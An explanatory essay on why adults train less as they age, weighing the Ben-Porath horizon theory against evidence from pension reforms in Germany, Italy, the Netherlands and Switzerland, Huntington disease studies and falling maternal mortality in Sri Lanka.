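Skills acquired early can make later learning easier, an effect economists call dynamic complementarity. For example, someone who understands statistics can learn a new forecasting method more quickly. If this effect is strong, people who leave school with more skills should train more throughout their lives, and the gap between them and others should persist or grow.

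Participation rates fit this prediction. The OECD reports that 70 per cent of adults with high literacy take part in adult learning, compared with 26 per cent of those with the lowest literacy. The OECD's *To what extent do adults participate in education and training?* found that 27 per cent of people who seldom use reading skills at work took part, as did 24 per cent of those who seldom use them in everyday life. Both comparisons could also reflect the jobs that good readers hold, because skilled jobs come with more training.

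Dynamic complementarity explains differences between people better than it explains why one person learns less with age. Further learning should become easier as someone accumulates skill, which would encourage her to learn more in middle age unless something else offsets it. The same effect gives people a reason to learn early, but Ben-Porath's argument implies that this reason weakens as they have less learning ahead of them, so it also depends on how much time they have left.

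Obsolescence has two opposing effects on training. When technology makes existing skills less useful, experienced workers have more to replace, so they have more reason to retrain. But if the new skills will soon be out of date too, the return on learning them is lower at every age, and the gap in training between old and young should narrow, as in Becker's proposed test. With a 4 per cent discount rate, a new skill that loses 3 per cent of its value each year is worth about 32 per cent as much to a worker with five years left as to one with thirty-five. If the skill loses 20 per cent a year, it is worth about 70 per cent as much.

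Older workers nevertheless seem to adjust less when demand for skills changes. Zakrzewska found that the average age of handicraft workers rose by 2.4 years over a decade as their number fell by a fifth, while the average age of IT professionals, one of the fastest-growing occupations, fell slightly. Within the same occupation, older workers in every country studied were less likely to use specialised software, by 5 per cent in Norway and 37 per cent in Korea. A shorter horizon would discourage older workers from moving into growing occupations, but so would the loss of pay when they leave a job where their experience counts, stronger legal protection for long-serving staff, and employers' reluctance to hire them.

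### Learning as a by-product of work

In the Ben-Porath model, people give up earnings in order to learn. In learning-by-doing models, they become more skilled by producing things, and the learning costs nothing extra. Suppose that each hour of work pays a wage w and adds g units of skill, each worth P over the rest of a career. The full reward for the hour is then

w + gP.

In the simplest version, g depends only on the job and on how familiar the worker is with it, so a newcomer of 58 learns as much in her first month as a newcomer of 28. Her shorter horizon still affects her behaviour, because P falls towards zero as retirement approaches, which weakens her reason to work extra hours. But the amount she learns in each hour falls only as less of the job is new to her.

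A temporary rise in wages can distinguish the two models. If learning takes time away from paid work, people should postpone it while wages are high. If they learn by working, they should work longer hours and learn more.

The survey gives the by-product explanation some support. Zakrzewska found that workers who have spent longer with an employer are less likely to learn by doing, even after allowing for moves within the company. Older workers also change jobs less often: 6 per cent of those aged 45 to 64 do so each year, compared with 17 per cent of those under 30. Among workers with similar education and jobs, the age gap is 14 points in learning by doing and 7 in training. This difference is hard to attribute entirely to a shorter horizon, because if learning by doing takes no extra time or effort, people have no reason to stop near retirement.

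However, workers have some choice over how much their jobs teach them. A 30-year-old may accept lower pay for a job that offers new tasks, while a 60-year-old may prefer a better-paid job that she already knows how to do. Changing jobs is then an investment, because the worker gives up pay and makes mistakes at first in order to learn. If older workers stay put because they have little time to make up for those losses, the shorter horizon has reduced their learning, even though the survey would show only long tenure and familiar tasks.

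### Employers have their own horizon

Employers often decide who trains. They help pay for 65 per cent of non-formal job-related courses, according to the OECD, and 61 per cent of them take place in the normal workplace. An employer recovers its training costs only while the worker stays, so it should consider how long she is likely to remain at the firm rather than how long she will keep working overall.

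Older workers may be a better investment than young ones by that measure. If yearly rates of job changing stayed constant, about 39 per cent of workers under 30 would still be in the same job after five years, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 45 to 64, not counting retirements. A firm might therefore prefer to train someone of 50 in a skill that pays off within five years. It should start to train older workers less only when they are close enough to retirement that losing them is a greater risk than losing a younger worker to another firm.

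The share of people in work who receive employer-funded training follows roughly this pattern, falling modestly from about 35 per cent at ages 30–44 to 29 per cent at 55–59 and 25 per cent at 60–65. But prejudice could produce a similar decline. Surveyed employers expect applicants aged 45 and over to fit a job less well and to be less willing to learn, and in hiring experiments applicants aged 50 got fewer interview invitations than younger ones with the same qualifications. Such prejudice would reduce training from the mid-forties onwards, well before retirement is near, and should leave a growing number of older workers wanting courses they cannot get.

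### Interest, access and missed opportunities

Unmet demand for training falls with age. The share of people who trained less than they wanted to drops from 28 per cent at ages 25 to 34 to 17 per cent at ages 55 to 65. Lack of time also becomes less of a problem. Among people aged 35 to 44, 15 per cent said that work or family duties had kept them from training as much as they wished, compared with 7 per cent of those aged 55 to 65. Family duties can therefore explain some missed training in mid-career, but not why people train less after their children have grown up.

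The OECD found that, across all ages, about half of adults had neither taken a course nor wanted one. Another 11 per cent had wanted to take a course but had not, and 13 per cent had taken one and wanted more. Among people who reported an obstacle, 48 per cent named lack of time as the main one and 13 per cent named cost. Most older people do not want to train. According to Zakrzewska, the share who wanted to take part, whether or not they did, falls from around 60 per cent at ages 25–44 to 37 per cent at ages 60–65.

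Declining interest can itself result from a shorter horizon. Someone who will retire in two years and sees no use for a new qualification will tell an interviewer that she doesn't want one. So will someone who has lost confidence in her ability to learn, or whose employer has never offered her anything useful. Interviewers ask about obstacles only when people say they wanted more training, so the survey cannot show why the others didn't want it.

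People may also turn down training that would have benefited them. Zakrzewska describes a study by Humlum, Munch and Plato of Danish workers who had been injured at work and could retrain with public support. Only 6 per cent of the middle-aged workers retrained. The researchers calculated that for 36 per cent of them, retraining would have repaid the government through higher taxes and lower benefits, and that retraining a similar share would have been best for the workers themselves. Those who retrained earned about 24 per cent more than before their injuries.

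Zakrzewska reports that the shortfall was concentrated between the ages of 40 and 50. Workers aged 20 to 30 and 60 to 65 retrained at close to the rate best for society. A shorter horizon can justify the low rate at 60 to 65, but a worker of 45 who retires at 65 still has twenty years to use a new qualification. Some of the decline in learning by middle age may therefore be a mistake, or a result of obstacles, rather than a sensible response to the time left. The study covers injured workers in a country with generous support, so the size of the shortfall may be very different elsewhere.

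Ordinary wage comparisons can exaggerate underinvestment in training. The OECD found that people who take non-formal job-related courses earn about 7 per cent more than others with similar education, jobs and personal characteristics, but it warns that more motivated and better-paid people may be more likely to train. If a one-week course caused the whole difference, it would repay a week's lost wages in about fifteen weeks, and almost every worker of 64 should take one.

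The best amount of training also depends on whose costs and benefits count. If a course leads someone to work for two more years, the government collects more tax and pays less in pensions. Neither gain goes to the worker, so she may reasonably refuse a course even when its benefits to society would exceed its cost. Zakrzewska describes the research on whether training delays retirement as inconclusive, with some studies finding that it does and others finding no effect.

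### Generative AI and the value of experience

Generative AI was just beginning to spread through workplaces when the survey interviews took place. It could change how much adults train at each age in several ways, and the theory gives different predictions for each.

If AI makes skills obsolete faster, the reward for learning falls most for young workers. Suppose depreciation rises from 3 to 10 per cent a year, with a 4 per cent discount rate and retirement at 65. A new skill then loses about 46 per cent of its value to a worker of 30, but only 15 per cent to a worker of 60. If AI instead makes learning quicker, it helps older workers learn skills that take a large block of time. When a one-year course that adds 10 per cent to pay takes only six months, the break-even horizon falls from 11 years to 5.5, so the course is worth taking until age 59 instead of 54.

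AI could raise or lower the value of skills learned on the job. Beginners often learn through routine work, such as drafting simple documents or fixing small errors in code. If AI takes over those tasks, beginners may learn less in their first years, while experienced workers who can judge its output become more valuable. But if AI gives beginners good answers that once took years of practice to find, experience becomes less of an advantage, and older workers lose some of the return on what they learned long ago.

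### Why age alone cannot identify the cause

If everyone retires at 65, each extra year of age takes one year off the remaining horizon. Any decline in training that researchers attribute to a shorter horizon could equally be due to slower learning, longer tenure or anything else that changes with age. A larger survey would not help, because it would still contain no two people of the same age with different horizons. Controlling for education and occupation removes some differences between generations but does not solve this problem.

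People retire at different ages, but mostly because of differences that also affect training. A healthy engineer who enjoys her work may plan to continue until 70, and she may take more courses than a bricklayer her age with a bad back. Her longer horizon might explain the extra courses, but so might her health, her interest in the work or her employer. She may also have decided to stay on because the courses made her job better.

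To isolate the effect of the horizon, researchers need something that changes the retirement age for some people but not for others of almost the same age and background. Pension reforms that apply only to people born after a certain date come close.

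## What happened when pension reforms lengthened working life

A reform with a birth-date cut-off can give people of the same age different horizons. Suppose a government closes an early pension to everyone born after 31 December 1951. A woman born that day can still retire at 60, but a woman born a day later has to wait until 63. They left school at about the same time and have lived through the same economy. If women born just after the cut-off train more than those born just before it, the later pension is the most likely reason.

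Studying a reform also rules out the possibility that people worked longer because they had received training. The World Economic Forum's *How can employers retain older workers?* (2016) describes research finding that German women over 50 were more likely to delay retirement when their employers offered training aimed at older workers.

Economists mostly study these reforms in two ways. In a regression discontinuity design, they compare people just on either side of a cut-off and look for a jump in the outcome. In a difference-in-differences design, they compare how the outcome changes over time in a group that a reform affects with how it changes in a group that the reform affects less or not at all.

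### Three more years for German women

Until 1999, German women could draw a pension at 60 if they had paid contributions for at least 15 years, including ten after the age of 40. A reform that year ended this option for women born after 1951, which raised the earliest retirement age for most of them to 63. The oldest women affected were about 47 at the time. The three-year difference between women born in December 1951 and those born in January 1952 is unusually large, because most pension reforms change the retirement age by about a month for each month of birth.

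Fürstenau, Gohl and colleagues (2023), in *Working life and human capital investment*, estimate that the reform raised on-the-job training by 4.4 percentage points, or 28.8 per cent. An earlier version with the same title (Gohl, Haan and colleagues, 2021) describes the data, which come from the Microcensus, a compulsory yearly survey of 1 per cent of German households. The researchers used interviews from 2005 to 2012 with about 30,000 employed women born in 1951 or 1952, who were then aged 53 to 59. The women reported whether they had taken part in any vocational training in the past twelve months, such as retraining or a course in computing, management or public speaking.

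Several checks support a causal reading. Neither the share of graduates nor the share of women from West Germany jumped at the cut-off. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved the cut-off a year earlier or later, to dates when the pension rules did not change, so it was not due to being born in January instead of December. The reform also had no effect on private courses, such as cooking or music, which, unlike job training, keep their purpose after retirement. If the cohort had simply liked learning more, it would probably have taken more of these courses too.

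The size of the effect is less certain. In the twelve birth months before the cut-off, 15.4 per cent of the women had trained, compared with just over 16.5 per cent in the twelve months after it. This raw difference is about a quarter of the published estimate. The published estimates are larger because the researchers fitted a line or curve to the monthly figures on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two at that point. Straight lines give a gap of 1.6 percentage points, which is not statistically significant without further controls, and cubic curves give a gap of 5.0 points. A preliminary version of the paper (Gohl, Haan and colleagues, 2019) estimated the increase at about 20 per cent. In 2021 the researchers calculated a cautious lower bound of 11.6 per cent for women who qualified for the old pension.

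They repeated the test with a household panel that followed 231 affected and 200 unaffected women. The difference-in-differences estimate was an increase in training of about two percentage points, significant only at the 10 per cent level. Because the panel asked about current training, only about 2 per cent of the women had reported any before the reform, so the increase roughly doubled the rate. The panel supports the direction of the effect, but it is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

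### Two reforms in Italy

Italian men in the private sector could once retire at any age after 35 years of contributions, so a man who had started work at 15 could retire at 50. In 1996 the government introduced a minimum age of 52, and by 2002 it had raised this to 57. *The Side Effect of Pension Reforms on Training* (Brunello and Comi, 2013) compared men born between 1945 and 1950, whom the change affected, with unaffected men born between 1942 and 1944. It estimated that each year added to the minimum retirement age increased the chance of training in a given year by 6.9 to 10.7 per cent.

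The sample contained 347 men followed from age 40 to 56. Only about 2 per cent of the 4,550 yearly observations included any training, so the result depends on roughly ninety cases. The lower estimate, which controls for training subsidies, is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

The survey's timing may also have inflated the estimate. Interviews began in 1997, just after the first increase in the minimum age, so the men reported earlier training from memory and later training at interviews every two years. If they had forgotten some of the older courses, training would seem to rise after the reform even if it had not. Brunello and Comi also used Italy's Labour Force Survey, which asks only about training in the previous four weeks and gave them about 106,000 observations. In those data, training rose by 4.5 per cent for each added year, a smaller estimate but one less vulnerable to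 faulty memory.

A second reform came during the sovereign debt crisis of 2011. It took effect ten days after its approval, leaving people almost no time to prepare, and delayed some workers' pensions by six or seven years. In *Late-in-life investments in human capital*, Chinetti (2022) used survey waves from 2007 to 2017 to study people aged 40 to 64 who were not yet eligible to retire, and calculated each person's earliest retirement age under the old and new rules. Training rose more among people whose pensions were delayed longer, by 0.7 percentage points (1.7 per cent) for each added year.

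This comparison has no single sharp cut-off, because the size of the delay depended on sex, age, sector and years of contributions. People with long delays therefore differed from people with short ones in ways that could also affect training. The result is causal only if, without the reform, training in both groups would have followed the same trend through a period of economic turmoil. The delays were also calculated as if everyone would work full-time without a break until retirement, which is unlikely for many Italian women.

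### The Netherlands and Switzerland

Montizaan, Cörvers and De Grip (2010), in *The effects of pension rights and retirement age on training participation*, compared male Dutch public-sector employees born in 1949 with those born in 1950. A major reform reduced pension rights only for the younger group. The younger men expected to retire later and took part in more training, but only if they worked in large organisations. Brunello and Comi describe the Dutch effect as small, less than half the size of the effect they found.

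The Dutch reform changed the men's wealth as well as their horizon. A man who expects a smaller pension has a reason to work longer, but he may also want to earn more in the years he would have worked anyway, and training could serve either purpose. The German study has some of the same ambiguity, because a woman who has to wait until 63 loses up to three years of pension payments.

Bauer and Eichenberger (2017), in *Endogenous aging*, studied an increase in Switzerland's statutory retirement age by comparing cohorts before and after the reform. The affected workers trained more, were more involved in their jobs, received more support from colleagues and spent less time on leisure. The theory can also explain the colleagues' support, since someone who spends an afternoon teaching a 62-year-old a new system has more to gain if she will be at the next desk for another three years. But colleagues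 may also have given more support because the workers were more involved in their jobs, and neither support nor involvement measures what the workers learned.

### Comparing the estimates

The German reform added three years at once, while the Italian estimates are for one additional year. Spread evenly over three years, the German increase of 28.8 per cent is about 9 per cent for each added year.

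| Study and data | Increase in training per added year | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Microcensus (Fürstenau and colleagues) | About 9% | 1.5 |
| Italy, 1996–2002, household panel (Brunello and Comi) | 6.9–10.7% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Italy, 1996–2002, Labour Force Survey (Brunello and Comi) | 4.5% | 0.05 |
| Italy, 2011 reform (Chinetti) | 1.7% | 0.7 |

The German and early Italian results are similar as percentages, but the German increase is about ten times as large in percentage points. Chinetti's estimate is the smallest as a percentage but the second largest in percentage points. The surveys count training so differently that the starting rates range from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. The agreement on an increase near 9 per cent is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

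The German result can be checked against the Ben-Porath formula, which gives the value of a unit of skill for a given number of working years left. If the earliest retirement age rises from 60 to 63, a woman of 53 has ten years until she can retire instead of seven. Suppose that discount and depreciation rates add up to 7 per cent and that b, the measure of how strongly learning responds to the value of skill, is 0.5. The formula then predicts that she will produce 30 per cent more new skill a year, which is almost exactly the published estimate. The next table shows how the prediction varies with her age and b.

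| Age | Years left, before and after | Rise in new skill, b = 0.35 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 13 → 16 | 7% | 13% | 62% |
| 53 | 7 → 10 | 15% | 30% | 185% |
| 56 | 4 → 7 | 28% | 59% | 533% |
| 59 | 1 → 4 | 100% | 261% | 170 times as much |

The average woman in the German sample was about 56, so the match at 53 is partly luck. At 56, Polachek and colleagues' average of 0.35 fits better. But the calculation also treats the share of women who train as if it were the amount they learn, and assumes that a woman's skills are worth nothing to her after she retires. In Germany, pensions depend on past earnings, so a course that raises her pay also raises her pension. *Working Life and Human Capital Investment* (Gohl, Haan and colleagues, 2020) includes this in its model. In that model, a longer career encourages training because a pension replaces only part of pay. The more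 it replaces, the less effect postponing retirement has on training.

### A legal year is less than a year of work

The calculation also assumes that every woman retires as soon as she can, which is far from true. Earlier research on the German reform, cited by Gohl and colleagues, found that employment among eligible women aged 60 to 62 rose by about 15 percentage points. Badalyan (2025), in *Retirement Age Reforms and Worker Substitutability*, estimates an increase of 17.3 points. Over three years, either increase amounts to only about half a year of extra work for the average woman, because many would have worked past 60 anyway and others stopped work without a pension. The gap between the assumed and actual increase is wider still in Sweden, where only about 10 per cent of people claimed a public pension at 61. *Labor Market Effects of an Increase in the Early Eligibility Age* (2025)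 reports that raising the earliest claiming age from 61 to 62 increased employment by at most 1.3 points.

Measured against actual working time, the response looks much stronger. A 28.8 per cent rise in training for half a year of extra work equals nearly 60 per cent for a full year. Brunello and Comi similarly calculated a rise of about 62 per cent for a full year of extra waiting. Many of the men in their sample had to wait for 35 years of contributions anyway, so each year the law added delayed the point at which they could retire by only about 0.2 years on average.

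The model produces increases that large in workers with four to seven years left only if b is between about 0.7 and 0.8. That is within the range of older estimates but about twice Polachek and colleagues' average. The response may therefore be stronger than the model can explain with a low b, or people may have expected their working lives to lengthen by more than they did on average. A woman of 50 who had planned to leave at 60 may have prepared to work until 63, even if poor health later made her stop at 61. Her employer also gained some certainty, because these women could no longer leave on an early pension at 60.

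### The response does not grow near retirement

In the Ben-Porath model, a later retirement age matters most to people close to retirement, so the gap in training between the two German cohorts should widen as the women approach 60.

In the Microcensus, the gap narrowed instead. In the household panel, the effect was about 2.5 points for women aged 45 to 55, and smaller and not statistically significant for those aged 55 to 59. Brunello and Comi estimated a 12.8 per cent increase per added year for men in their forties and 10.6 per cent for men aged 50 to 56. These differences between age groups are too imprecise to show that the response weakens with age, but none is in the direction the model predicts. Gohl and colleagues said the narrowing was expected because both cohorts had little time left by then. That would be true if both had to stop working at about the same age, but women in the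 younger cohort could expect to work up to three years longer.

Training that comes in large courses could explain the pattern better than learning that people can adjust in small amounts. If a course takes six years to repay its cost, women who retire at 60 should take it only until they are 54, and women who retire at 63 until they are 57, so the reform changes the decision only between those ages. At 59, neither group should enrol, because even retiring at 63 leaves only four years to repay the cost. For the one-year course with a break-even horizon of 11 years, the affected ages are 49 to 52. With a mixture of such courses, the reform would raise training mainly among women in their early and middle fifties, as the German data suggest.

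### Graduates responded and others did not

Gohl and colleagues found that the German reform raised training among women with a degree by about 12 percentage points, or 35 per cent, but had almost no effect on training among women without one. Yet the reform lengthened careers in both groups, raising employment at ages 60 to 62 by 9.5 per cent among women with a degree and 8.2 per cent among those without. That difference is far too small to account for the gap in training.

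The 2020 version of the study gives a theoretical reason why graduates might respond more. If schooling makes later training more productive, an extra year of work gives graduates more reason to train. But graduates already train more, and diminishing returns weaken that incentive, so theory alone doesn't determine which group should respond more. The first effect appears stronger in the data, but differences in access to training could produce the same pattern. Only 11.7 per cent of non-graduates born in 1951 had trained in the past year, compared with 31.7 per cent of graduates. Having to work longer won't lead a cleaner to take a course if her employer offers none and she knows of none that would raise her pay.

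The result for graduates also gives a rough check on the overall estimate. Graduates made up about 19 per cent of the sample, so if their training rose by 12 points and nobody else's changed, the average increase would be about 2.3 points. That is closer to the lower German estimates than to the published 4.4. The graduate result can still be compatible with the published figure, because the estimate for non-graduates is too imprecise to rule out a modest increase.

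In Italy, Chinetti also found a stronger response among better-educated people, as well as among men. Brunello and Comi found only a small difference by education, about 12 per cent against 9.6 per cent per added year, which could easily be due to chance.

### Workers or their employers

A later retirement age lengthens the employer's horizon as well as the worker's, and the German surveys did not record who suggested or paid for a course. Gohl and colleagues point out that the theory works the same way if the firm decides. But if firms did decide, the effect would show how they respond to a longer horizon and would be weaker evidence about how people decide to invest in themselves.

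Badalyan's findings make the employer's role plausible. After the German reform, employment rose most among women with specialised skills and among those whose employers would have struggled to replace them. Before the reform, firms could not stop these women from leaving at 60. An employer that expects to keep a specialist until 63 has good reason to update her skills at 58. A role for employers would also help explain the Dutch result, because large organisations usually have bigger training departments. But in Germany the estimated effect was slightly larger in firms with fewer than 50 employees, though the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference.

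Chinetti's results suggest that workers, rather than their employers, decide whether to train more. For each year added to working life, the likelihood that an employer sponsored a worker's training fell by 0.8 percentage points, even though total training rose. Self-employed people, who have no employer to decide for them, increased their training by 4 per cent. However, people were no more likely than before to pay for courses themselves, so it is unclear who paid for the extra courses.

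Brunello and Comi also looked at training subsidies, which lower the cost of a course without changing the worker's horizon. They found no significant effect on older workers' training and concluded that raising the retirement age was the more effective policy. However, the sample included so few training episodes that they could have missed a moderate effect. An earlier study that included workers from age 20 found that subsidies increased training.

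### More courses and perhaps more learning

All these estimates are based on whether people took a course. Like the OECD's participation rates, the Microcensus measure does not distinguish a woman who trained for a day from one who trained for six months.

Brunello and Comi also had data on the length of training. Total time in training rose by 7.8 per cent for each added year, slightly less than the rise in the share of men who trained, so the average course became a little shorter. Because total time rose, men were not just splitting the same amount of training into more courses.

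Course lengths also pose a puzzle for the horizon explanation. Most job-related courses in the OECD survey were short enough to repay their cost quickly, so women in their mid-fifties should have taken the useful ones under either set of pension rules. The reform should have changed decisions mainly about courses that were longer or had small benefits. The Microcensus may count more of these, since the examples in its question include retraining and career development. If it doesn't, a longer career may affect training through motivation or an employer's attitude, as well as through the time left to use a particular skill.

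Higher pay would be better evidence that people learned something valuable. In the German household panel, the reform had no significant effect on wages before age 60. However, the sample of about 430 women was too small to detect anything but a large change, and some returns would have come after 60.

### When early retirees took more courses

*Are Older Workers Willing to Learn?* (Ruhose, Thomsen and Weilage, 2020) studied a German policy that shortened careers. A 1996 law allowed people to enter partial retirement from age 55. Under the most popular arrangement, they worked full-time for the first half of the contract and took paid leave for the second, receiving about 70 per cent of their previous net pay throughout. A typical participant was a man who signed up at 59, worked until 62 and then left for good. He had little financial reason to learn new job skills, so by the horizon argument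 he should have taken fewer courses in them.

The researchers examined enrolment at West Germany's publicly funded, low-fee community learning centres. Most people in partial retirement were men, so the reform should have had more effect in counties where men aged 55 to 64 made up a larger share of the population. Participation did rise more in those counties after the reform. Almost all the increase was in work-related courses, which mostly taught computer skills. The researchers class these courses as cognitively demanding. The increase appeared only when the affected cohorts reached the age of early retirement.

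The centres did not record which students were in partial retirement, so the study links the policy to the courses only through the age structure of each county. Some new students may also have been replacing learning they would otherwise have done at work. A man who had relied on his company's computer courses and technical staff might have taken an evening class after he left, without learning more in total.

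Ruhose and colleagues conclude that older people are willing to learn even without a financial reward. Free time is part of the explanation. Someone who has stopped working gives up no pay to study, so the largest cost of learning in the Ben-Porath model disappears along with the financial return. A course can then be worthwhile for small benefits, including the pleasure of learning. But enjoyment does not seem to have been the main motive, because courses in languages or the arts gained few or no students.

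Computer skills were also useful outside work. A man who retired in 2005 might have benefited from the course for another twenty years, using a computer to write to his grandchildren or manage his bank account. Retirement shortens the horizon only for skills whose value depends on having a job.

The women in the German pension study had no comparable change in free time, because they were all still employed when they answered the survey, whether their earliest retirement age was 60 or 63. When the retirement age was higher, they did more job training, but the amount of private courses they took did not change. This makes it unlikely that older workers train less simply because they have lost the ability or the wish to learn.

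## What happened when people expected shorter or longer lives

Pension reforms lengthen working life by a few years, mostly for people in their fifties. In the Ben-Porath model, a few extra years at the end of a career should barely affect a 20-year-old's decisions about schooling. Schooling should respond only if the change in horizon is very large or affects the chance of dying early in adult life. Researchers have found examples of both in an inherited disease that shortens healthy life by decades and a sudden fall in deaths from childbirth.

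### Same risk at birth, different news

Huntington disease is an incurable inherited brain disorder whose symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50. It causes involuntary movements, impairs thinking and leads to death about twenty years after the first symptoms. A person with one affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it will develop the disease unless they die of something else first. Since 1993, people at risk have been able to take a genetic test that shows whether they have the mutation.

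Two people who each have an affected parent therefore start life with the same risk, and chance decides whether each inherits the mutation. If both take the test at 20 and only one carries it, she learns that she will probably stay healthy only until her mid-forties, while the other learns that she can expect a normal life. Both grew up with the disease in the family and wanted to know their status, so neither fact can explain differences in their later choices.

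Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared the education of people with and without the Huntington's mutation, using data from a study of Huntington families at 44 research sites. They looked at people who had taken the genetic test before they were 30, and included carriers only if they had no symptoms before 35. Of the carriers, 36 per cent had completed a bachelor's degree, compared with 66 per cent of the non-carriers. The gap was still about 30 percentage points after adjusting for age, sex, race and country.

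Few people take the test, so the researchers also used a larger group who had learned their status from their symptoms. Someone whose symptoms begin at 20 learns about the disease before she could finish college, while someone whose symptoms begin at 40 made her decisions about college without knowing. The next table shows the differences among people who had finished high school.

| Group | Healthy until about age | Compared with | Started college | Completed college |
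|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested before 30, carriers | 45 | Non-carriers tested before 30 | Not reported | −30 points |
| Symptoms began at 17–24 | 25 | No symptoms by 30 | −14 points | −33 points |
| Symptoms began at 25–30 | 31 | No symptoms by 30 | No significant difference | −14 points |

The timing fits the horizon explanation. People whose symptoms began between ages 25 and 30 were as likely as others to start college, because they did not yet know they would become ill, but they were less likely to finish.

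Job training followed the same pattern. Oster and colleagues asked a smaller group whether they had ever trained for promotion or advancement. People whose symptoms began between 20 and 30 were 27 percentage points less likely to have done so than people who had no symptoms by 40, and those whose symptoms began between 31 and 40 were 12.5 points less likely. The first estimate implies that such training almost disappeared among people who fell ill early, but its size is doubtful because only 14 per cent of participants aged 35 to 60 had taken any.

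They had also worked for fewer years, which alone would have given them fewer chances to train. They had taken less of the training meant to pay off later, but they were no less likely to have taken other job training, such as courses an employer required.

### Early symptoms and other rival causes

Early symptoms might keep people from finishing college by making study harder, whatever they expected about the future. Oster and colleagues checked this with two tests of mental ability. Scores fell very little in the first few years after symptoms began, although movement problems grew much worse. Depression doesn't seem to explain the results either. About half the people with the disease reported some depression, as did about half the participants who had never been at risk. Reports of depression rose in the year symptoms first appeared and returned to their earlier level by the next year.

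People whose symptoms began between 25 and 30 were 7 percentage points less likely than others to have finished high school, years before most of them could have known they were ill. They may have differed from the comparison group from the start, so their lower rate of college completion is weaker evidence than it looks. People whose symptoms began between 17 and 24 had finished high school at the normal rate.

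The genetic test comparison avoids the problem of symptoms because the carriers had none. But the people who joined the study may not have been representative. Half of people at risk carry the mutation, yet the study included 114 young tested carriers and only 36 non-carriers. If the non-carriers who volunteered were unusually well educated, the study would overstate the education gap. The same bias should then appear among people tested between the ages of 35 and 45, after they had finished their education. In that group, non-carriers were 7 percentage points more likely than carriers to have a degree, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

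The response is also large relative to the financial incentive. Oster and colleagues calculated how much a degree adds to the lifetime earnings of a 25-year-old, discounted at 3 per cent a year. The gain was about $330,000 for someone without the mutation and about $267,000 for a carrier whose symptoms come later in life. A carrier loses only about a fifth of the return because she still has some twenty healthy years to earn. Yet carriers completed degrees at little more than half the rate of non-carriers. Money alone could produce such a big difference only if many of these students were close to undecided about getting a degree. Carriers may also have wanted to spend their healthy years on something other than study, or to have children sooner. Those would be responses to a shorter life too, but they aren't part of the calculation in the Ben-Porath model.

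### Two elasticities

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. In the 2012 working paper, Oster and colleagues put the elasticity of college completion with respect to life expectancy at about 0.40. At that elasticity, if healthy life became 10 per cent longer, the share of people completing college would rise by 4 per cent, for example from 30 to 31.2 per cent. In the published article of the same title, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) give an elasticity of around 1.0 for college attendance, which means the same increase in healthy life would raise an attendance share of 30 per cent to 33 per cent.

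The two numbers refer to different decisions, so the later one does not simply correct the earlier one. The estimate also depends on the comparison group. The 0.40 figure comes from people who learned their status through symptoms. In the same working paper, the comparison of people who took the genetic test gave 0.89 for college completion. The researchers preferred the symptom figure because so few people choose to be tested, and those who do may react more strongly to the result.

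The elasticity for job training was higher still, at 1.41. One reason may be that people value college for more than its effect on pay. About 10 per cent of those with the earliest symptoms completed a degree even though they had almost no time to earn a return on it. In that group, the predicted rate of training for advancement was zero.

### Acting on the horizon people believe in

Most people at risk of Huntington disease never get tested for it. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) followed 1,001 at-risk people who had not been tested when they joined a ten-year study. Fewer than 10 per cent took the test during the study, although it cost at most a few hundred dollars.

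Examiners also judged from each person's movements how likely she was to have the disease. When they were at least 99 per cent sure that people had it, those people put their own chance at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them thought they had no chance of carrying the mutation.

Their decisions matched these beliefs. After adjusting for age and sex, people who knew they were carriers were more than twice as likely to have retired as people who knew they were not. People who were uncertain retired at the same rate as non-carriers, though a person with an even chance of being a carrier should fall somewhere in between. This was true even when their symptoms implied a risk of 90 per cent or more. Decisions about marriage and children showed much the same pattern.

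Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people partly choose what to believe. A hopeful belief makes the years before the illness happier, but it leads to decisions that turn out badly for someone who is a carrier. As symptoms appear, the likely harm from those decisions grows, so testing becomes more attractive. In the data, people with more signs of the disease were indeed more likely to take the test.

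This study did not examine schooling, but the education figures are probably consistent with it once we account for the fact that people who take the test are better educated to begin with. People tested between 35 and 45 were 14 to 21 percentage points more likely to hold a degree than untested people, whatever their result. Without that adjustment, the figures seem to contradict the study, because untested people had completed college about as often as young carriers who had taken the test, and much less often than non-carriers. Compared with the older testers, young carriers were roughly 17 to 24 points less likely to hold a degree, while young non-carriers were only 6 to 14 points more likely. So most of the gap between young carriers and young non-carriers probably arose because carriers cut back on education after learning their result, as they would if they had previously been planning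 for a normal life. The groups are small, so this division of the gap is only approximate.

People therefore act on the horizon they believe they have. An untested 30-year-old carrier has as many healthy years left as a tested one, but she retires, and perhaps studies, like someone who will live to 80. A change in mortality can alter schooling only if families notice it.

### Safer childbirth and girls' schooling in Sri Lanka

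Comparisons between countries have produced conflicting results on whether longer lives lead to more education. They are also a poor test, because much of the difference in life expectancy comes from deaths in infancy. A child who reaches school age has already survived infancy, so a fall in infant deaths does not give her more years to use what she learns. Differences in diseases such as malaria also confound the comparison, because children who are ill less often can attend school more regularly even if nobody expects them to live longer.

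Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009), in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, avoided both problems by studying deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. These deaths happen after schooling ends but early in adult life, and they directly affect only women. In Sri Lanka, maternal deaths fell from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 live births between 1946 and 1953, as the government built health centres, provided free ambulances and controlled malaria. Women had five children on average, so the old rate meant a lifetime risk of about 9 per cent, and parents would probably have noticed such a large fall.

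The researchers measured how much girls' education changed between 1946 and 1953, subtracted the change for boys in the same district, and checked whether girls gained more on boys in the districts where maternal deaths had fallen furthest. Better schools or healthier children would not distort the result as long as they helped girls and boys equally.

Safer childbirth added 1.5 years, or 4.1 per cent, to the years a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65. As a result, among girls young enough for their education to be affected, literacy rose by about one percentage point (2.5 per cent) and schooling by 0.17 years (4 per cent). The implied elasticity of education with respect to life expectancy is between 0.6 and 1.0. This is in the same range as the higher Huntington estimates, although learning to read and finishing college are very different decisions.

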